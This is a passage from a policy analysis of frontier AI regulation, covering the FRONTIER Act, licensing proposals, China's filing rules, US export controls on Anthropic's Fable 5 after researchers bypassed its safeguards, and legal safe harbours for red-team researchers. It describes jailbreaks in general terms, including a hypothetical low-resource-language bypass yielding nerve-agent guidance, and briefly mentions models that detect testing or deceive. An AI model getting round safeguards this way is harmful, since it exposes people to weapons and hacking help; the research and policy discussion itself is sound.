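If a verifier concludes that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. The 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a cautious firm could deliberate for weeks beforehand. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives verifiers little guidance.

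Victims of a disaster could rarely sue the verifier. A verifier that held a licence when it assessed the model is immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of that model, except claims for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The exception does not cover property, so a hospital chain that lost $2 billion in equipment could not sue the verifier. Victims who can sue must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that acted consistently with its legal duties has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law.

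Without some protection from liability, there might be no verifiers, because a small nonprofit could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But full immunity for negligence goes further than necessary. A cap on damages, for example, would keep a verifier solvent and still make carelessness expensive. As the bill stands, the main penalty for a negligent verifier is the loss of its licence, which the Under Secretary imposes only after discovering the failure. Victims could still try to sue the model's developer, which the immunity does not protect.

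The bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. Journalists would have to rely on the redacted versions that developers publish. Developers may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, security and personal privacy, and must describe the nature of each redaction. If the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days, but members of the public cannot ask for a review.

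The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can see the whole report and the evidence behind it, whereas in Illinois the developer may redact the state's copy. This access makes secrecy towards the public easier to accept, but outsiders still cannot independently check whether the Under Secretary is acting on what the reports contain.

### The Great American AI Act and state laws

The bill began as part of a larger proposal. In early June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers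 of advanced AI". Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the section on frontier models as a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

H.R. 9925 omits the three-year freeze. Its pre-emption clause, which sets aside state law in favour of federal law, covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Two, disclosure and outside audits or verification, are limited to catastrophic risk. The third, incident reporting, covers safety or security incidents involving an AI model more generally. States could still pass general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and decide what AI their own governments buy. A state could therefore keep its rules for a benefits chatbot like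 Maryland's.

The three areas cover most of what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require of frontier developers. Whether the Act would preempt those laws depends partly on the meaning of "new". The ban on enforcing state laws suggests that existing ones would be preempted too, but a state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acted is not a new obligation, and a court might agree. SB 813 would probably survive on any reading, because it imposes no duties on developers.

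If the bill pre-empts existing state laws, California's framework law, in force since January 2026, could lapse at least a year before a federal duty replaces it. The pre-emption clause has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply from the day the president signed the bill. The federal duty to publish a framework begins a year later at the earliest, and the duty to hire a verifier later still. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty begins.

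The bill would also make the gap for laboratories without revenue harder to fix. Its pre-emption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers below the bill's own thresholds, so Illinois could not extend its audit to developers with high spending and low revenue, such as the $12 billion laboratory. Only Congress could cover them, since the Under Secretary has no power to lower the thresholds.

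In return, states could help enforce the federal law. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the verifiers' reports and could sue a developer for penalties or an injunction, unless the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. This would matter most under an administration reluctant to bring cases itself, but it would not help if that administration had never licensed a verifier.

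Supporters of pre-emption argue that several state regimes for the same few companies would waste effort. This is a fair point about audits, since explaining the same biology tests to auditors in five states adds little safety. The argument is less convincing for a permanent ban on stricter state rules, because the states have so far moved faster than Congress, and much of the bill's section on transparency and audits is copied from their laws.

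### Support, objections and prospects

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington in September that the company supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of developers' work. A few days earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had urged Congress to act before it adjourned and argued that federal rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

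OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require these assessments, so that one set of standards governs assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. In a blueprint published in June, it recommended "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes the states' recent frontier laws into federal law (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single national regime would be simpler for OpenAI, and it would also serve safety because a licensed verifier would see more of the company's work than any state law now requires. The endorsement is only partial, and OpenAI's support for outside assessment in general doesn't show that it would accept a stronger power to order corrections.

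Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" and "only the first step". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it since the June draft. Industry critics could argue, as the Business Software Alliance did against California's auditing laws, that mandates are arriving before standards have settled. The bill would address this by letting verifiers propose and revise their own methods. Freedman of Fathom thinks this is the only workable approach, because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. But this flexibility means that two licensed verifiers could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and a developer could hire the more lenient one as long as that verifier kept its licence. Congress's audit office, the GAO, would report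 every year on the number of verifiers and their independence, which might at least reveal the problem.

The bill has made little visible progress. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and had taken no further action as of early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). But members had not reached a consensus and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats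 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

H.R. 9925 had apparently not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. That would at least give them a chance to rewrite the revenue test and the rules on corrections.

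## Licensing developers before they train or release a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could put a new model on sale before its verifier had examined it. A developer licence would reverse that order by making it illegal to train or release the model until an official gave permission. It would also shift the burden of proof to the developer. A company being audited can carry on until somebody else finds and proves a failing, but a licence applicant has to produce the evidence itself and wait if that evidence is missing or ambiguous.

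In the Illinois example, a company gave a new model to 2,000 employees without the promised biology test. If the company had needed a licence for wide internal use, it could not lawfully have given them the model until an official had accepted the test results.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case for such licences. They point out that a government can license either the company or the activity, and that the licence can cover development, deployment or both. In practice this gives three kinds of licence.

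| Licence for | What a developer may not do without it | What an official can examine |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Build frontier models at all | Owners, security, staff and procedures |
| A training run | Start that run | The planned computing power, the protection of the weights and a forecast of the model's abilities |
| A release | Make the finished model widely available | The model itself, including its abilities and safeguards |

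Officials cannot test a model before it is trained, so a licence for a training run has to depend on the developer's precautions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before the run begins. A release licence can depend on tests of the model, but by then thieves may have copied the weights and staff may have used the model for months. Some developers may never release a model and sell only what it helps them invent. The paper therefore considers development licences a useful complement to release licences, and cites two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

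The paper recommended licensing only for the riskiest AI, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. The risk looks much greater now that two OpenAI models have taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. It is harder to judge whether other approaches are inadequate, because the European Commission has not yet inspected a model and Illinois's audits have not begun.

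### Hawley and Blumenthal's two proposals

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants. This was essentially a licence for the company, and the framework set no test scores that a model had to reach. Blumenthal hoped that Congress would act within months (*Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*), but it did not.

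The senators' next bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), gave more detail on access than their previous one but less on licensing. Introduced in September 2025, it would require the Energy Department to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover well-funded laboratories whose sales are too low for the main duties of the FRONTIER Act to apply.

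The department would offer classified tests, including attempts to bypass safeguards by teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would arrange independent assessments where feasible and give each developer a formal report. A developer that co-operated fully could release its model even if the model failed every test. The bill thus gives the government a strong right of access, enforced by a ban on releasing any model, even a harmless one, whose developer refuses access, for example by withholding training data.

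This was apparently deliberate. The bill is meant to give Congress evidence for later decisions, and the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including "licensing requirements". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Starting with compulsory testing is a sensible way to learn what a pass mark should be, although testing may not be able to answer some of the programme's questions. The programme must estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, and no laboratory test of a single model could show how likely that is.

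### Permits in the Ban Superintelligence Act

The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), a 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Laboratories would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI that falls short of superintelligence, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

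The department's secretary would decide what counted as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten.

An adjustable threshold avoids the problem of a fixed number becoming outdated, but it gives one political appointee a great deal of discretion. Wilkins is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. Even after Democrats take the majority in January, the bill would need either the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation or enough votes to override a veto.

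### China's filing system

China already requires approval before release for many AI services. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots open to the public. In practice, a provider waits for the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to accept the filing before it launches. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, after the regulator had cleared it.

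The provider first tests its own service. A technical standard from February 2024, followed by a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks. They include discrimination, infringement of privacy and copyright, inaccurate answers in sensitive fields, and content that incites subversion or otherwise violates "core socialist values". The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The provider submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office decides.

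China therefore has numerical pass marks, which the American proposals lack. It can set them because the tests mostly concern forbidden content, and the state decides what is forbidden. The same marks would be a poor guide to severe risks. If a model refused a dangerous request 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting an answer. Under the 2024 standard, providers should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but the standard sets no test or score for these abilities.

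The system covers services more directly than models, though a provider that builds on another company's model is supposed to choose one the regulator has already accepted. The measures exempt organisations that do not offer their AI to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a dangerous model internally without this approval. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, which is good evidence that prior approval need not stop an industry from operating. It is weaker evidence about the kind of approval proposed in the West, because a specialist test for cyberattacks takes far longer than a check of 1,000 answers.

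### Registration and suspension in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains two requirements that resemble a licence but are weaker. Section 4(k) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the details change.

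This resembles a licence because operating without the statement is illegal, but the bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary for AI Security reject a statement that is complete and truthful. A company could describe its owners accurately and then train a model with no security. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that spends $1 billion on AI. The register would still be useful because a regulator needs to know who the developers are and whom to call in an emergency. Congress could also attach safety conditions to it later.

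Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But developers could operate until the secretary acted, and the secretary would have to justify the order. If a developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

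The deadlines also favour the developer. A provisional order served on 1 March would lapse by 15 April. The developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. To keep the model suspended, the secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. If the secretary acted too slowly under section 8, the model could return to the market, whereas a slow licensing decision would keep it off.

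No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry ten years in prison.

Several other proposals would also let the government stop a model rather than approve it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar blocking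 power and a duty of care for AI companies. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could halt a model only over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The FRONTIER Act would also make it hard for states to introduce their own licences. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new requirements related to catastrophic risk on developers, including "registration, accreditation, or other approval".

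### The White House considers approval before release

The Trump administration came close to proposing mandatory approval in May 2026, after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. On 4 May, the New York Times reported that officials were considering requiring government oversight of models before release, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). An executive order would create a group of officials and technology executives to design the process, with a formal government review as one option. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) adds that some officials wanted early access to models without the power to block their release. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should go through a process and be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug"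 (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

The idea had been dropped by 21 May, when the draft order was voluntary and expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. President Trump still postponed the signing that day because the order "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each just spoken to him. The order Trump signed on 2 June kept the clause against licensing.

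Ten days later, the government took two Anthropic models off the market by another route, export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut the models down for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality.

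The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government published no technical case to check its account against.

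The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time and CAISI had tested it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). In return for the government dropping the export licence, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

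On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved it in July.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both concluded that this amounted to licensing. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Cato's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) opposes drug-style approval but still considers it preferable to what happened in June. A statutory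 regulator would at least have to give reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would impose some of these requirements. It would also be the government's only means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although an administration could try to avoid it by citing some other danger.

### What advance permission could achieve

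The best argument for a licence is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so an emergency order would come too late. The same is true if thieves take the weights during development. If a model stays on the company's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did. An attacker might still do great damage in the meantime, but the case for requiring a licence is stronger for publishing a frontier model's weights than for selling access to it.

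A licensing requirement also gives evaluators bargaining power. If OpenAI had needed the UK institute's report on GPT-6.2 Astra to get permission to release the model, it would have had a strong reason to give the institute more than four working days and to answer its questions quickly. Refusing access would have prevented the release, not just led to a fine.

### Incumbents, politics and delay

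Licensing can protect companies that already have licences from new competitors. The application fee would matter little to anyone who can afford a frontier training run, but a new company may have no other product to sell while it waits for a licence, and no staff who know the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, suggest subsidies for smaller developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, so it is understandable to suspect that large developers want licensing for their own benefit. But if the account of the calls to the president is right, the heads of Meta and xAI helped stop even a voluntary scheme, which suggests that not all large developers expect to benefit.

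A regulator that depends on the industry for expertise may come to see risks as the industry does. Anderljung and colleagues propose outside experts, wider consultation, and waiting periods before officials can join companies they regulated. Political favouritism may be the more immediate danger in Washington. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute influenced the decision. Published criteria would have made this easier to judge.

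*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects on constitutional grounds that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech resembles an unlawful prior restraint. This would be a serious problem for a system like China's, which judges answers by their political content. A licence that covered only a model's hacking and weapons abilities would probably be easier to defend.

Delay can also reduce safety, because security teams need capable models to find flaws before criminals do. Foreign developers would not have to wait for an American licence. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in the UK institute's hacking tests, so a six-month review might end just as a similar model became available for anyone to download. The delay could still help if defenders used it to repair their systems, but a year-long review would achieve much less.

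### What drug and nuclear regulators have

Regulators will find it hard to license a model as safe without knowing what result would show that it is. Anthropic observes that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypassed safeguard. Before June, nobody had announced that a filter that worked 99% of the time would be enough. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for rating bypasses by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The scale would help officials rank individual bypasses, but not decide whether a whole model is fit for release.

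The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a firmer basis for its decisions than an AI regulator would have. A company needs clearance before it tests a new drug on people, and must then provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials before it sells the drug. These trials compare outcomes for patients who took the drug with outcomes for similar patients who did not. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, so evaluators rely on substitutes such as a simulated company network. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested, and its users may look for ways to make it dangerous. Developers also keep adding tools to a model after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same formula.

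Nuclear licensing resembles the AI proposals more closely. Under its traditional process, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, much as a government might license a training run and then a release. Engineers can trace how pumps, valves and power supplies might fail and estimate the chance that the core will be damaged. The commission's benchmark for that chance is about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. But an AI model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and much of its risk depends on what people decide to do with it.

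Both regulators also have institutions that would have to be built for AI licensing. Görgen notes that Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and the agency publishes its evaluations. The White House's draft order would have assigned testing to intelligence agencies, which normally keep such work secret.

But these standards took decades to develop. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required proof that new drugs were safe. It did not require proof that they worked until 1962. The United States had licensed power reactors for well over a decade before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. Until then, officials relied on engineering judgment and wide safety margins.

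An AI regulator could similarly begin with conditions it can already check. It could refuse a licence to a developer that failed to protect its weights, gave outside evaluators too little time or left a serious finding unanswered. It would have much more trouble defending a refusal based on a score of 62 instead of 60 on a biology test. GPT-6.2 Astra would be a harder case than either, because its hacking abilities are not in doubt and the decision would depend on its safeguards. The regulator would first have to decide how many hours of attack the safeguards should withstand and from which attackers, and OpenAI would then have to prove that they met that standard.

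## Legal protection for researchers who test without a contract

Once a model is on the market, anyone with an account can test it, and academics and journalists often do so without asking the developer. They have no contract and usually no more access than other customers. The developer can close their accounts and may be able to sue them.

### What a developer can do to an uninvited tester

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared company policies and found that the leading developers' terms of service forbade much of the testing that exposes serious faults. Many terms banned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. These bans were meant to stop criminals but didn't clearly exempt researchers.

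The paper, many of whose authors do such research themselves, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it had a plagiarism problem, and gave no warning or reason. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars and was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A suspension can also halt an academic's unrelated projects if they depend on the same account.

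According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing milder subjects or sharing their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with their research. As the paper acknowledges, it leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether, so it can't show how much research is lost.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, though how it applies to hostile prompts is uncertain. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Journalists also have some reason to worry, because when OpenAI sought to dismiss the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

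Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on problems such as a chatbot giving racist advice, which may not count as a "security" flaw. Researchers who test open-weight models at least don't risk losing an account.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover research into other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of research into AI safety. Opponents included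 the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would apply to any disc player containing AI.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption. It accepted that the research is important and probably does not infringe copyright. But it found that researchers were held back by the developers, who ran the services and could shut out anyone who violated their terms, rather than by section 1201. The techniques that researchers described, such as adding text to a prompt so that it passes a filter, probably do not violate that section. One opponent's lawyer had told the Office that it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full in October 2024.

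The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win because the Office had indicated that these techniques do not violate section 1201. This is a fair reading, but the Office reached its view on a limited record, and a court might disagree. The decision also does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Office suggested that Congress "may wish to act".

The U.S. Copyright Office is considering requests for new or expanded exemptions in a new round of its Section 1201 proceeding. Petitions were due in August 2026, and the Office has sorted the requests into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Even if one of the classes covers AI research, an exemption would not start until October 2027. The Office's reasoning also implies that an exemption would not stop a developer from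 closing a researcher's account.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue. The developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, give up claims under section 1201 and waive the terms of service that forbid the tests. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

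In return, researchers would have to follow published rules that require them to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for tests of image generators, because some images are illegal to produce for any purpose.

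The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, making each institution responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers seeking Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the developer could run an open appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Researchers need both promises because, even if protected from lawsuits, they cannot work without an account.

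*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a developer can quickly see which system is affected and how to reproduce the flaw. It also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour and accept many kinds of flaw, not just security bugs. A coordinating centre would pass reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who reports it to one developer may not know whom else to tell.

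Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who thought the scope remained ambiguous. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that would reliably defeat their safeguards on weapons questions. People had to apply or be invited, so these programmes gave little protection to uninvited testers. The most widely accepted promise of legal protection is probably the one in the EU's Code of Practice.

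### What the Code of Practice offers

The Code forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators they admit after a model's release for testing the model or publishing their findings. It therefore provides both kinds of safe harbour. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

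This is a stronger promise than most companies made in 2024. It protects evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, but it does not clearly cover researchers who never applied or whom the developer turned down.

The AI Act itself does not fill this gap, because only the Commission can use Article 92 to demand access to a model.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

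European law does give researchers an access right against large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask these companies directly for data that is already public. To get internal data, a researcher must be vetted by a national regulator, which then makes the request to the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, and the law firm Matheson describe the steps:

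1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. If not, the researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. For most large platforms that country is Ireland, whose regulator makes the final decision in both cases.
3. The regulator checks seven criteria. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, keep the data secure, ask for no more than the project needs, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish the results free of charge.
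4. If the researcher passes, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can seek changes, go to mediation or challenge the request.
5. Both sides sign any necessary agreements and the researcher gets access, which the regulator can later withdraw.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how one of the first applications failed. A team from two Dutch universities, including two people who had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team could not prove that they were academics because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts.

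Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for writing something like a grant application when the regulator needed a legal filing that could survive a court challenge. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but it favours rich universities over small nonprofits.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the first came from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read its AI Overviews. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research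 institute GESIS, reports that no applications had been approved by mid-September. The right to public data has had more effect so far, and the Commission has fined X in a case about it.

The procedure will soon matter for AI developers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. It is unsettled how far the duties extend to chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. They also think the underlying model's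 training data and design are relevant, because both affect the information users receive.

Even on a broad reading, Article 40 gives researchers a right to data rather than to a model. A vetted researcher might obtain records of how often a filter blocked a certain kind of question, but could hardly demand a copy of the model without its safeguards. The article does not cover a chatbot with 20 million European users, however dangerous its model is.

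### A dangerous answer in Frisian

Suppose a Dutch university team finds that a popular chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in English but explains it when asked in Frisian. The team used ordinary paid accounts, whose terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards.

If only the developer's terms apply, its automated checks may close the team's accounts after a few dozen attempts. The team can still report the flaw, but it would be admitting a breach of contract. A cautious university lawyer might advise the team to say nothing, and then the developer would not learn that its safeguard fails.

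With a legal safe harbour, the team can report the flaw and later publish a paper without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. It may still lose its accounts before it has checked whether Welsh and Basque have the same effect as Frisian. A technical safe harbour would let it finish checking, or at least get the accounts back on appeal. If the coordinating centre existed, other developers would also hear about the Frisian flaw.

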